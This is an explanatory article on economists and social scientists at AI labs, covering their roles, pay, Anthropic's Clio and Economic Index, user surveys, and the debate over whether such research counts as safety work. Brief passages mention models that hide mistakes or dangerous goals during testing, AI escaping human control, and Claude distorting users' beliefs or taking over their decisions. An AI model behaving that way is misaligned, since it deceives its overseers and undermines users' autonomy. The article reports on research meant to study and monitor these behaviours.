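# Social scientists and economists at AI labs: the jobs, the research and the debate over safety

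## The teams and the skills they hire for

AI companies employ economists, sociologists, survey researchers and policy researchers to study how their products affect work, people and institutions once they are in use. This field is called societal impacts research. Its researchers try to find out which tasks people give to chatbots, whether firms that adopt AI hire fewer people, how heavy use changes the way people think, and what governments could usefully do about these effects. The main groups are at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab.

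Alignment researchers work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. They study the model itself, including whether it hides its mistakes or behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. Societal impacts researchers study the effects of AI on people, which can be large even when a model behaves well. For example, a model that does exactly what an accountant wants may also change how many accountants a firm needs. Anthropic makes a similar distinction. It describes its Alignment team as working on the risks of AI models and on keeping future ones "helpful, honest, and harmless", and its Societal Impacts team as studying how AI affects people. But the Societal Impacts team also writes tests of Claude's behavior and works with the staff who train it, which brings some of its members close to alignment work.

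### The teams

Deep Ganguli started Anthropic's Societal Impacts team alone, and by December 2025 it had nine people. They study conversations with Claude in bulk, interview users, and use what they learn to change the product. For their largest interview project, they invited Claude users to describe what they hoped for and feared from AI, and nearly 81,000 took part.

Anthropic's economists form a separate team, Economic Research. Its best-known product is the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on which work tasks people use Claude for. Peter McCrory is head of economics. The team seems to have grown out of policy work, since an older Anthropic listing with the same description of the role was titled *Economist, Policy*.

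In 2026 the company brought both teams into the new Anthropic Institute. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, the institute also includes the Frontier Red Team, whose staff stress-test models to find the limits of what they can do. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, leads the institute as Head of Public Benefit. Besides economics, its agenda covers threats to society, the behavior of AI systems in everyday use, and the governance of AI that helps to build its own successors. The founding hires include Matt Botvinick and Zoë Hitzig. Botvinick, a neuroscientist by background who came from a fellowship at Yale Law School, leads work on AI and the rule of law. Hitzig, who had studied AI's social and economic effects at OpenAI, joined to connect the economics research to the training of models.

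Anthropic also has a Public Policy organization, led by Sarah Heck, that is separate from the Institute, which does research and publishes it. The policy staff cover subjects on which the company already has a position, such as export controls and energy prices, and aim to help shape AI governance around the world.

OpenAI's economic work began in its policy research group. In October 2024 the company appointed its first chief economist, Aaron "Ronnie" Chatterji, a Duke University professor who had coordinated the US government's $52 billion semiconductor program and served as chief economist of the Commerce Department. OpenAI (2024) said Chatterji would study growth, job creation and long-term labor trends, and that it hoped the work would help businesses "grow and compete". Pamela Mishkin led the economic research team for a time and left in May 2026.

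Google DeepMind's work is the furthest removed from present-day data. Its researchers ask what comes after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Post-AGI economics is the part of this research that studies how growth, income and power might work in such a world. DeepMind first advertised for a "Senior AI Economist". Business Today's *Google DeepMind to study how economies function after AGI* (2026) reported that by January 2026 the company wanted a Chief AGI Economist in London, who would report to Shane Legg, DeepMind's co-founder and chief AGI scientist. The title later became Director AGI Economics, and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago took the job in May.

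Imas was one of three prominent professors the companies hired in 2026. Anthropic hired the other two, Chad Jones of Stanford University and Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia. Korinek leads an effort there on how AI could change the nature of economic activity. According to *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026), all three had already published on the possible economic benefits of very advanced AI and are on leave from their universities, as is Chatterji. Tiku lists better pay, possible stock options, computing power, and data unavailable to outsiders as attractions. These hires are a poor guide for most applicants, because each professor arrived with an established reputation and has a university post to return to.

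### What the companies want from applicants

The job listings are a better guide. Anthropic's *Research Economist, Economic Research* (2026) went up on 10 February and its *Transformative AI Research Economist, Economic Research* (2026) on 1 April. Google DeepMind's *Research Scientist, Social Sciences, Post-AGI Research* (2026) followed on 18 June. Three more have no posting date: Anthropic's *Research Scientist, Societal Impacts*, OpenAI's *Economist* and Google DeepMind's *Director AGI Economics*, the job that Imas filled. OpenAI's listing is on its own careers page. The others are copies on job boards, and some may have closed since.

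| Post | Degree | Methods | Programming | Experience | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Research Economist (Feb 2026) | Economics PhD | Causal inference, econometrics, machine learning | Python, R, SQL or similar | Strong record of empirical research | $275,000–370,000 |
| Anthropic, Transformative AI Research Economist (Apr 2026) | Economics PhD, or close to finishing | Growth theory, macroeconomic models, scenario forecasts | Python, Julia or similar; AI coding agents | Research that takes transformative AI seriously | $300,000–405,000 |
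| Anthropic, Research Scientist, Societal Impacts (undated) | No PhD line; bachelor's or equivalent | Analysis of usage; tests of model behavior | No language named; must be at ease with the technical infrastructure around models | Machine learning systems; societal research optional | $350,000–850,000 |
| OpenAI, Economist (undated) | PhD in economics or a related quantitative field | Causal inference, structural models, applied microeconomics | SQL, plus Python, R or the like | 3–5 years in industry or policy research | $266,000–385,000 plus equity |
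| Google DeepMind, Research Scientist, Social Sciences (June 2026) | PhD in sociology, political science, law, philosophy or another listed field, or equivalent experience | Experiments and new research methods preferred | None listed | 2 years of AI research and 2 of social research | Not given |
| Google DeepMind, Director AGI Economics (undated) | PhD in economics or a related field, or equivalent experience | Economic modeling, simulation, institutional economics or forecasting | Python an advantage | Leading an independent research agenda | Not given |

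Causal inference is the set of statistical methods for telling what caused an outcome from what merely accompanied it. If firms using AI grow faster than firms that don't, the AI may have helped, or thriving firms may have money to spend on new tools. An economist would look for something that gave some firms the tool early for reasons unrelated to how well they were doing, and compare those firms with the rest. In structural modeling, the researcher writes down an explicit model of how workers and firms make decisions, fits it to data, and uses it to work out what would happen under conditions nobody has yet observed. This skill matters so much for the Transformative AI post because its holder has to publish forecasts of output, productivity and unemployment for several possible paths of AI progress.

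People often describe these careers as "non-ML", meaning that they need no background in machine learning, the branch of computer science behind modern AI. This is roughly true for the economists. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic requires an economist to have trained a model, although both list machine learning among the useful statistical methods. About half of Anthropic's technical staff had no machine learning experience before they joined, according to the company's *Shape how AI meets the world*. However, all three economist posts below director level require programming, because the data consist of millions of records, too many to analyze in a spreadsheet.

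The Societal Impacts post suits a sociologist least, despite its name. Anthropic wants people who have worked with machine learning systems and treats earlier research on society as "a plus but not required". The job is to study how people use Claude, build tests of whether it gives safe and good advice, and help the training staff fix problems that show up in the tests. It also pays the most. The $850,000 at the top of the range is a little misleading, since the range covers both junior and senior hires, but even the bottom is $75,000 above the bottom of the Research Economist's range. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic is competing for engineers, who cost more than economists.

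DeepMind's social sciences post is the most open to other disciplines. It accepts PhDs in sociology, political science, law, psychology and philosophy, among others, and does not list programming as a requirement. However, it requires at least two years of machine learning or AI research. A social scientist who has studied AI for two years might be able to argue that this counts, but DeepMind lists social research as a separate requirement, so relying on that argument is risky. The duties also include building "measurement infrastructure", which probably involves coding. Of the six posts, only the directorship requires neither programming nor AI research.

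Few listings call for survey or interview skills, and none of these six requires survey design or interviewing, even though the teams do a lot of both. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and held 53 long interviews. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), which the economics team published on 23 November, is based on 66 interviews with people at 58 companies. These skills are useful on the job but don't seem to be what gets people hired. A researcher whose strength is interviewing would benefit from also having a skill that the listings name.

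Policy research experience helps applicants slightly more. OpenAI counts it toward the three to five years of experience, and DeepMind accepts research on law or political institutions. The closest thing to a dedicated policy research job is at the Anthropic Institute, which was hiring a small analytical staff at its launch to pull together the parts of its agenda and publicize the results.

OpenAI lists its Economist post under Finance, which is unusual for a job that is supposed to produce evidence for governments. For its Transformative AI post, Anthropic wants a candidate who treats the scenarios as live questions and "not speculation to be hedged against". This is sensible, since somebody who thinks the premise is silly will not model it well, but it means the team selects for a belief about AI as well as for modelling ability.

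### Ways in short of a permanent post

Fellowships are the main route for people without a long record. On 1 May, Anthropic (2026) advertised a four-month, full-time fellowship in economics and policy, starting on 20 July. That advertisement has closed, but the company said it would take applications for later groups on a rolling basis. Fellows receive $3,850 a week, plus about $15,000 a month for computing. Each fellow has a mentor. The mentors include McCrory and Maxim Massenkoff for economics and Clark for policy. Fellows aim to produce public work, such as a paper, by the end.

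The entry requirements resemble those of the permanent posts. Applicants need fluent Python and a strong technical background in computer science, mathematics or physics, while experience in economics or policy research is again only a plus. They also need the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada, because Anthropic does not sponsor visas for fellows. Fellows do not get the internal data that is the usual reward of working at an AI company, and mostly use public models and outside sources.

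Between 25% and 50% of earlier fellows received a full-time offer, a very good rate for a fellowship. The figure is a somewhat weaker guide for economists, because the program began in AI safety research and only later spread to other teams. Most of those earlier fellows were probably engineers and safety researchers.

OpenAI's arrangements suit people who already have a university position. Its economists in residence work part-time while keeping their professorships. OpenAI lists three: Annie Liang of Northwestern, Avinash Collis of Carnegie Mellon and Prasanna Tambe of the Wharton School. Doctoral students can come as visiting researchers, and the three listed are from MIT, Berkeley and Harvard Business School. OpenAI's team also supports scholars elsewhere in pursuing their own projects through the Economic Research Exchange. Its first group has 14 projects, most led by academics at universities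 in the United States and Europe.

Anthropic also makes research grants to outside scholars, and has run a pilot that gave some external researchers aggregate data on how people use Claude. Economists who want the data more than the job may be better off with arrangements like these.

### Anthropic's study of its own hiring

The best evidence on how many junior posts there will be comes from one of the teams themselves. On 16 October 2026, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) reported in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* on how AI agents had changed jobs at Anthropic, their own employer. An agent is a model that carries out a multi-step task largely by itself. According to Dominguez (2026), in *The Agent Workforce Kit*, the researchers combined personnel records, logs of agent activity, calendars, internal messages and hiring managers' interview scorecards, and then talked to 17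 employees. They also used a staff survey from April.

Their main finding is that juniors make up a shrinking share of technical staff. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), which quotes the study at length, reports that between early 2025 and mid-2026 the junior share of technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, and the junior share of all technical staff from 21% to 14%. A falling share doesn't necessarily mean that fewer juniors were hired. Anthropic tripled in size in a year and went on hiring more technical people than before. If technical hiring had also tripled over the period, a fall from 27% to 9% would leave the number of juniors hired unchanged. The published figures don't show how far that number fell.

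Some managers think AI caused the change. In the April survey, around a third of machine learning managers and a fifth of software managers reported hiring less because of AI, while a majority of managers said they were looking for different skills. But a company growing this quickly might prefer experienced people anyway. The researchers' evidence on productivity is somewhat stronger, because they followed the same employees over time and found that output rose as each took up new AI tools. The rise therefore can't be explained by the keenest users having been better workers all along, though people may take up a new tool just as they enter a busy period. The researchers themselves caution that "tool adoption is not random".

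The source is also a reason for suspicion, because all the figures come from Anthropic, which sells the agents in question. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) reports that outside researchers interviewed by the Guardian doubted the study's motives and framing, with a stock market listing approaching. But it would be strange for a company to advertise its product by reporting that it keeps young workers out of jobs, and Anthropic's researchers admit that none of the company's measures for protecting staff directly address the slowdown in junior hiring.

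Wilmers and colleagues found that hiring managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgment, and less on technical expertise in a particular domain. Their priorities have changed because agents produce far more than anyone can check. Even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents wrote, so the scarce skill is knowing what to give the agents and which of their results to distrust. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, adds that junior engineers have traditionally carried out well-defined tasks for somebody else, work that managers now believe an agent can do.

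The study is mostly about engineers, so its findings can't be assumed to apply to economists. The first requirement in the economist listings is still a doctorate, so applicants still need expertise in a domain. But the labs want the same independence from economists. Anthropic wants economists who have led projects "from conception to publication", and OpenAI wants people who will organize and carry out their own projects. The Societal Impacts post is a partial exception, since Anthropic hires for it at junior level and wants people who can take direction.

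Coding may also come to matter less in hiring tests than in the work itself. TechSpot's *Anthropic manager drops coding interviews after realizing Claude is better at them* (2026) reported that Felix Rieseberg, an engineering manager at Anthropic, dropped coding interviews in October 2026 because Claude did better at them than most applicants. He is only one manager, and he was hiring engineers. The fellowship still includes technical assessments. It isn't obvious what would replace such tests. Hochstein suspects that Anthropic has no separate interview for judgment and tries to infer it from the ordinary technical interviews.

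Finished work is probably the best evidence an applicant can offer. Anthropic tells candidates to put independent research, a thoughtful blog post or open-source code at the top of the résumé. A social scientist could offer a small study of AI use, with a question they chose, data they found and cleaned, and code that anyone can run. A candidate who has only run analyses that a supervisor designed has a weaker case, because AI agents are taking over that work.

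## How the researchers measure AI's effects

The companies' researchers rely on evidence of what people do with AI and what they say about it. For the first, they use usage data, the records of what people ask an AI system to do. This data is hard to use, even for the companies that hold it, because the conversations are private and there are too many to read. Anthropic handles this with Clio, a tool that sorts conversations into topics without researchers reading each one.

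### How Clio works

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe the method in *Clio*, with examples from a public collection of chats. In one chat, a user asks for a caption for a social media video on why local small businesses should use video marketing. Clio first records features of the conversation, using ordinary code to count the turns and a Claude model to identify the language. The model also writes a one-sentence summary of the request and is told to leave out anything private.

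Clio then converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A standard algorithm called k-means groups summaries whose embeddings are close together. Claude reads a sample from each group and gives the group a title, in this case "Create engaging social media captions for diverse topics". Finally, Claude arranges the groups under broader headings, placing this one under digital marketing for businesses.

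The summary in this example changed "video marketing" to "digital marketing". This change does no harm here and helps with privacy, because a vague summary is harder to trace to a person. Clio also drops any group with too few conversations or accounts. A model then checks the remaining descriptions and removes those that could identify a person or a small organization, such as a business with 15 staff.

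Tamkin and colleagues audited a Clio run on 5,000 conversations and found no private information in the final groups. This result does not guarantee privacy, and the mathematical methods that can are hard to apply to free text. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) investigates whether an attacker could extract private details from Clio's output.

Clio is fairly accurate. Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics, and Clio put 94% of them under the right broad heading, compared with 5% for random guessing. Artificial conversations are probably tidier than real ones, so the team also checked 200 real conversations by hand and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most errors came from long conversations about several things, where the summary left out some requests. This weakness probably matters more now that people give Claude longer tasks.

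Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so Anthropic can afford to do it often. Its safety staff also use Clio to catch misuse.

### The Anthropic Economic Index

The Anthropic Economic Index uses Clio to study how people use AI for work. For the first report, in February 2025, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) matched a million conversations to O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of the tasks in each occupation. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* describes the procedure. O\*NET has nearly 20,000 task statements, too many for Claude to choose from at once, so it works down a tree from broad categories to a single task.

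Claude also labels how the person and the model worked together, as either automation or augmentation. In automation, the user hands the task over, either giving an instruction and taking the result or pasting in error messages until the code runs. In augmentation, the user works on the task with Claude, such as by revising a draft over several turns, asking for an explanation, or having Claude check finished work.

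Computer and mathematical tasks made up 37% of the conversations. Handa and colleagues classed 57% of all the conversations as augmentation and 43% as automation. They also reported that about 36% of occupations showed AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks, while only 4% showed it in three quarters.

For the 36% figure, a task only had to appear in 15 conversations from five accounts, out of a million, to count. Claude also can't identify a user's occupation, so a question about diet from somebody who wants to lose weight may count as a dietitian's task. The Index therefore shows that people use Claude for this kind of work, but it doesn't show that dietitians do.

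Later reports added more measures. In January, Anthropic (2026) published an analysis of a million conversations on Claude.ai, its consumer service, and a million records from the API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software, all from one week in November 2025. Claude now also estimated how long a person would need for each task, how much education the text required, how many of the decisions the user left to Claude, whether the task was for work, coursework or personal use, and whether it succeeded. By its own grading, Claude succeeded at 67% of tasks on Claude.ai and 49% through the API. The researchers compared these labels with human ratings on a small set of transcripts and claimed only that the labels were directionally accurate.

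On Claude.ai, automation overtook augmentation in August 2025, but by November augmentation led again, by 52% to 45%. Little can be concluded from this reversal, because Anthropic had added features that encourage collaboration and switched to a newer model for the labeling, although it says such switches usually have modest effects. The difference between products is much larger, with automation making up about three quarters of use through the API.

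In March, Anthropic (2026) reported that use of Claude.ai had become more varied. The ten most common tasks fell from 24% of conversations in November to 19% in February, partly because programmers were moving to other Claude products. Personal use rose from 35% to 42%.

The March report also compared people who had joined at least six months earlier with newer users. The experienced users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, and about 3 points more likely when both groups were doing the same task. Practice may explain the difference, but people who got poor results from Claude may also have stopped using it, which would make those who stayed look more skilled.

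For the June report, Anthropic replaced its one-week samples with continuous sampling and began classifying what each conversation produced. Explanations were the most common output, at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15%. The typical chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the typical session in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, took a single human prompt. The share of automation therefore depends heavily on which product people use, even when the task is the same.

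The results also depend on which company's product is studied. OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT*, published in September 2025, used automated classifiers in a similar way on messages from ChatGPT's consumer plans. By mid-2025, more than 70% of those messages were unrelated to work, and only about 4% concerned programming. The categories don't match the Index's exactly, but the gap is too wide for definitions to explain. Claude attracts programmers, so the Index doesn't represent AI use in general.

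### From minutes saved to national growth

The January report also estimates how much AI could raise American labor productivity, meaning output per hour worked. It uses a method from a study that Anthropic published in November 2025.

Claude estimates that a competent professional would need 3.3 hours to do the typical request without AI, and that the user took about 15 minutes with it, which is about 13 times faster. The economists use the natural logarithm of this speedup, about 2.6, as the gain on the task. They multiply the gain by the share of working time that the occupation spends on the task, and then by the occupation's share of all US wages. For example, programmers spend an estimated 23% of their time writing and maintaining code. If the speedup applied to all of that time, it would add about 0.6 (0.23 × 2.6) to the gain for programmers. The effect on the national total would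 be much smaller, because programmers earn only a small part of all US wages.

The economists add up these weighted gains across all tasks and occupations. They count tasks that rarely or never appear in the data as having no gain, so the national figure is much smaller than the speedups on individual tasks. They spread the total, a one-time rise in productivity, over ten years. This comes to 1.8 percentage points a year, enough to double the growth rate the United States has had since 2019.

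These estimates assume that every task succeeds. Claude classified only 61% of the software development requests as successful, so the gain of 2.6 falls to about 1.6. When the economists made the same correction for all tasks, the national estimate fell by a third or more.

| What the calculation counts | Estimate from Claude.ai | Estimate from the API |
|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds | 1.8 points a year | 1.8 points a year |
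| Gains reduced for failed tasks | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Gains reduced for failed tasks, and slow tasks hold back the rest | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Even the corrected figures may be generous, because the correction treats a failed attempt as saving no time, when in practice it wastes some.

The bottom row accounts for bottlenecks. A teacher who plans lessons faster still spends the same hours in the classroom. The economists represent this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. It is 1 in the first two rows and 0.5 in the bottom row, which means that tasks depend on each other. At 1.5, where workers can shift toward the tasks AI does best, the estimate before counting failures rises to between 2.2 and 2.6 points.

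The calculation also assumes that the whole economy adopts AI within ten years, which probably makes the estimate too high, and that AI stops improving, which makes it too low. The data predate Claude Opus 4.5, and models have improved a great deal since.

The time estimates are a weaker point because they come from Claude. On 1,000 software tasks with recorded completion times, Claude's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering. Developers' own estimates scored 0.50. Claude is nearly as good as a developer at telling long jobs from short ones, but this is weaker evidence that its estimates of time saved are the right size. Claude estimated an average time saving of about 80%. Most randomized trials have found less, between 14% and 56%, and some have found that AI slowed people down. One likely reason for the difference is that the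 chats don't include the time people spend checking and fixing Claude's work afterward.

The estimate depends even more on an assumption in a footnote. The January sample was ten times larger than the November one, so it included many more rare tasks. The economists counted only tasks that appeared at least 200 times, a cutoff they chose because it reproduced the earlier result of 1.8 points a year, so the agreement between the two studies is not independent confirmation. Counting every task that appeared at least 15 times would have raised the estimate to about 5 points. Anthropic says the figure is not a prediction, and it is more useful for showing which assumptions matter.

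The Index starts from records of use, whereas Anthropic's 2026 economic scenarios assume a path of AI progress and model what would follow for the economy. Such modeled results depend heavily on how one task is connected to another. In the productivity calculation, raising the elasticity from 0.5 to 1.5 roughly triples the estimate, and researchers can't determine from usage data which value is right.

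### Asking people directly

Conversation records don't show how people feel about AI or what they do with its answers. To find out, the Societal Impacts team built Anthropic Interviewer, a version of Claude that conducts interviews. Anthropic first tested it on 1,250 professionals.

In December 2025 the team used the interviewer for its largest interview project. For one week the team invited everyone with a Claude.ai account, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, the interviewer asked what people would have AI do for them if they could wave a magic wand, whether AI had ever taken a step toward that, and how AI could develop in ways that went against their values. It based its follow-up questions on their answers, which Claude then sorted into categories.

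The largest group of respondents, 19%, mainly wanted to do better work. Most respondents, 81%, said AI had taken a step toward what they hoped for. The most common worry was unreliability, at 27%, followed by jobs and the economy and loss of human autonomy, both at 22%. Worry about jobs and the economy was the best predictor of a person's overall attitude to AI.

The economists then compared the interviews with the usage data. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) reports that for every additional 10 percentage points of an occupation's tasks that Claude does, the share of people who saw a threat to their own job was 1.3 points higher. People early in their careers worried more than senior ones.

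These results are less reliable than the sample size suggests. The interviewer did not ask directly about occupation or career stage, so Claude inferred them from passing remarks, and could work out career stage for only about half the respondents. The average productivity rating of 5.1 on a seven-point scale is also easy to misread, because 2 meant "no change" and all five points above it meant improvement.

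Anthropic (2026) solves part of this problem by asking people directly about their work in the Economic Index Survey, launched on 22 April. Each month, the company uses a banner or an email to invite a random sample of people whose personal accounts are at least two weeks old. The questions cover how their work has changed, what they expect over the next year, and what they hope an economy shaped by AI will look like in ten years.

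The June report gave the first results, from about 9,700 people whose answers Anthropic could link to their use of Claude. Over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. Only 10% thought they were likely to lose their own job in that time, but more than a third thought a junior colleague had a more than 60% chance of losing theirs.

People who handed whole tasks to Claude were more optimistic about their pay and job security than those who worked alongside it. This could mean that delegation makes people more valuable, or that enthusiasts delegate more. Anthropic found much the same pattern after controlling for how long people had used Claude, but length of use is only a rough measure of enthusiasm.

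The main problem with both studies is that they survey only Claude users. Epoch AI, a research group, surveyed American adults with the polling company Ipsos in March and April 2026 and found that 3.0% to 4.4% had used Claude in the past week. The linked sample is even narrower because Anthropic left out people with fewer than five sessions. About 30% of respondents worked in computer and mathematical occupations, which make up 4% of US employment, and only 12% were women.

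Inviting Claude users at random makes the sample representative of Claude users at best. The sample leaves out people who tried AI and gave up, and those who avoid it on principle. Some interviewees said they had lost work to AI, but the sample can't show how common that is. Questions about who loses from AI need a sample of the general population. Anthropic has also run a survey of this kind in the US, and found that only 15% of Americans trust AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used.

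### What usage data cannot show

Miles McCain, who built the version of Clio used in the 2024 paper, says the team must guess at AI's effects outside the chat. A conversation in which Claude writes a contract can look the same whether a lawyer then signs the contract unchanged or throws it away.

Pamela Mishkin, formerly of OpenAI, says such data will not show whether a worker is about to be replaced. The employer makes that decision and may never mention it to a chatbot. Suppose two bookkeepers use Claude to prepare invoices. One uses the time saved to take on more clients, while the other's firm decides it needs one fewer bookkeeper. Their conversations could be identical until the second bookkeeper leaves and stops using the work account. If the firm then automates the work through the API, the new traffic will not show who used to do it.

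Payroll records would fill part of this gap, because they cover the same people over time and show who loses a job, who takes a pay cut and whom firms stop hiring. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) combined American payroll records with the Index's labels and found that employment of young workers had fallen in occupations where people use AI mostly for automation, but not where they use it mostly for augmentation.

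Payroll records don't show which employers use AI. An occupation can also shrink because interest rates rose or because firms hired too many people a few years earlier. To separate AI's effect from these other causes, researchers would need to know when each firm adopted AI and for which tasks, so they could compare staffing at early and late adopters. AI companies have some of that information in their business customers' accounts, while employers, payroll firms and governments have the staffing records.

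## Whether this work makes AI safer

Linking payroll records to AI adoption would help economists measure job losses, but people disagree about whether such measurements make AI safer. Much of the disagreement is about catastrophic risk, the chance that AI causes mass harm through misuse or by escaping human control. Some people count societal impacts research as safety work because it uncovers harms in real use and leads to better models. Others find it valuable but think it does little to reduce catastrophic risk. Still others believe social and economic disruption could itself lead to catastrophe.

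### The case that it is safety work

Before releasing a model, a company can test only for problems that somebody has thought of. Tamkin and colleagues argue that such tests can't cover every use, so developers also need to look at how people actually use the model. Anthropic says it uses the Societal Impacts team's findings to change Claude's behavior, create new evaluations and improve its products.

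Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied a harm that would be hard to find in a laboratory. They used Clio to search 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations for signs that Claude might distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgments on the user's behalf or take over personal decisions. In one pattern, users asked Claude for word-for-word romantic messages and instructions on when to send them, over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, and apparently sent the messages largely as written. Some people who had sent messages drafted by Claude later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

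Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, which could badly distort somebody's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. That still involves a lot of people, given how many use chatbots. The researchers saw only single conversations, so they mostly measured potential harm and could confirm actual harm in only some cases.

### The case that it does little about catastrophic risk

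*Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), by the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, highlights four kinds of job at AI companies: technical safety research, some governance research and advocacy, the design of company policies for releasing models safely, and information security. 80,000 Hours chose these jobs because they address direct routes to catastrophe. Developers lack alignment methods that will keep working on much more powerful systems, laws and company rules may fail to contain the risks, and somebody may steal a dangerous model. Societal impacts research and labor economics are not on the list. Its *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers* (2024) describes jobs aimed at catastrophic risk as "much more likely to be beneficial" than others.

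However, a job's absence from the list doesn't mean that 80,000 Hours ranks it low. The group last revised the guide substantially in August 2024, before the Economic Index existed, and it might count an economist who designs AI policy as a governance researcher.

The reasoning behind the list is harder to dismiss. If a model hides a dangerous goal during testing, knowing which jobs its users do won't reveal the goal. And Clio finds patterns across many conversations. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it is not useful for spotting a single case of extreme misuse. One person planning a biological attack would be such a case.

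People who want limits on AI development also complain that a company can study the effects of its products in detail while building new ones as fast as it can. In the Atlantic article *Anthropic Is at War With Itself*, Wong (2026) describes Anthropic as a company that warns loudly about AI's dangers but "can't quite bring itself to slow down".

Economists can work on catastrophic risk more directly. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?*, a guide for researchers, recommends that they ask which risk their work addresses, and how. One of its examples comes from contract theory, the study of how to pay people whose actions the employer can't fully observe. A well-known result is that when an employer doesn't know everything a worker is able to do, the best contract pays the worker a fixed share of the output. The proof assumes that nothing the worker does can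 severely harm the employer. That assumption may not hold for a powerful AI agent, and nobody yet knows what the best contract is without it. Work on this problem would be much closer to alignment research than to the Economic Index.

### The case that disruption is itself the danger

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could lead to catastrophe even if no system ever turns against its users. They say economies and governments serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't run without them. Around 60% of US GDP goes to pay for labor, and consumer spending makes up around 70%, so companies need people as workers and customers. Governments need people as taxpayers and officials.

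If AI becomes a better or cheaper substitute for people in nearly every role, this dependence disappears. Firms that keep humans in charge of decisions lose business to firms that don't. Less of the economy's income goes to workers, who then have less influence over what companies produce. A government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. But citizens would then depend on the state for their living, and the state, no longer dependent on their work, would have less reason to listen to them.

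Kulveit and colleagues expect a loss of human influence in one area to speed up losses elsewhere. For example, companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money lobbying for rules that let them replace more.

People as a whole could lose power even if every AI system does what its owner asks, so alignment research can't solve this problem alone. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want economists, political scientists and sociologists, among others, to work on it. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this loss of power.

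*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose power. It is reasonable to question this assumption, since mass unemployment might reduce the spending that pays for AI investment, or voters might restrict AI while they still can. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect countries that hold back to fall behind.

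Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also want more attention to society, although they have a very different view of where AI is heading. They favor a broad set of defenses, with alignment as only one part. They call resilience, society's ability to absorb harm and keep working, "the most neglected component today".

Kapoor and colleagues call AI transformative but expect the speed of human and organizational change to limit how fast it transforms society. They see existing institutions as a source of stability, though in need of serious reform. Narayanan and Kapoor had already rejected the idea of AI as something like a separate species in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Kulveit and colleagues, by contrast, expect competition to push people out of the institutions that Kapoor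 and colleagues rely on for stability.

This disagreement affects what social scientists should study. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the most useful work is to measure how much influence people still have and find ways to preserve it. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, researchers should look for whatever prevents society from benefiting from AI or coping with its harms. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up the discovery of drugs that then spend years in clinical trials, so researchers need to work out how to make the trials faster.

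Anthropic has promised some work of both kinds. It wants the Economic Index to give early warning of disruption, and it plans research on where society most needs to invest in resilience against security risks from AI. But neither argument shows that this research must happen inside an AI company. Measuring AI's share of corporate decisions would probably require a company's data, but reforming clinical trials would not.

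### Whether the findings change what the company builds

Societal impacts research counts as safety work only if somebody acts on the findings. The best evidence that Anthropic does so comes from Clio. In one run, Clio grouped many conversations in which different accounts asked for search engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, and the automated classifiers that flag harmful chats had missed the network. Staff investigated, concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them. They also caught accounts that used an identical prompt to generate sexual role-play, and others that were reselling access to Claude.

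Anthropic relaxes some of Clio's privacy protections for this purpose. It keeps small groups it would otherwise drop, and a few authorized staff can trace results back to individual accounts. It does not ban accounts based on Clio's output alone.

Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to check the classifiers. They had a Claude model score how concerning conversations were, then compared its scores with the classifiers' flags. The scores and flags mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71 across groups of conversations. However, the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text and flagged harmless requests for help with résumés and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures.

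Anthropic responded to the research by improving its detection of coordinated misuse, according to The Verge article *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything* (Field, 2025). McCain told Field that Clio had become an "important part of our safety monitoring stack".

The research clearly changed how the Safeguards team, which detects and blocks harmful uses, works. There is less evidence that it changes Claude itself. The Societal Impacts job listing includes work on improving the models, but a listing only describes what a company intends. Most of the team told Field that they would like Anthropic to use their research more in its models and in products such as Claude Code. Ganguli met Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, every month, and they often discussed how to do this. The team was also tiny for a company of more than 2,000 people, and it had more ideas than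 it had time to pursue.

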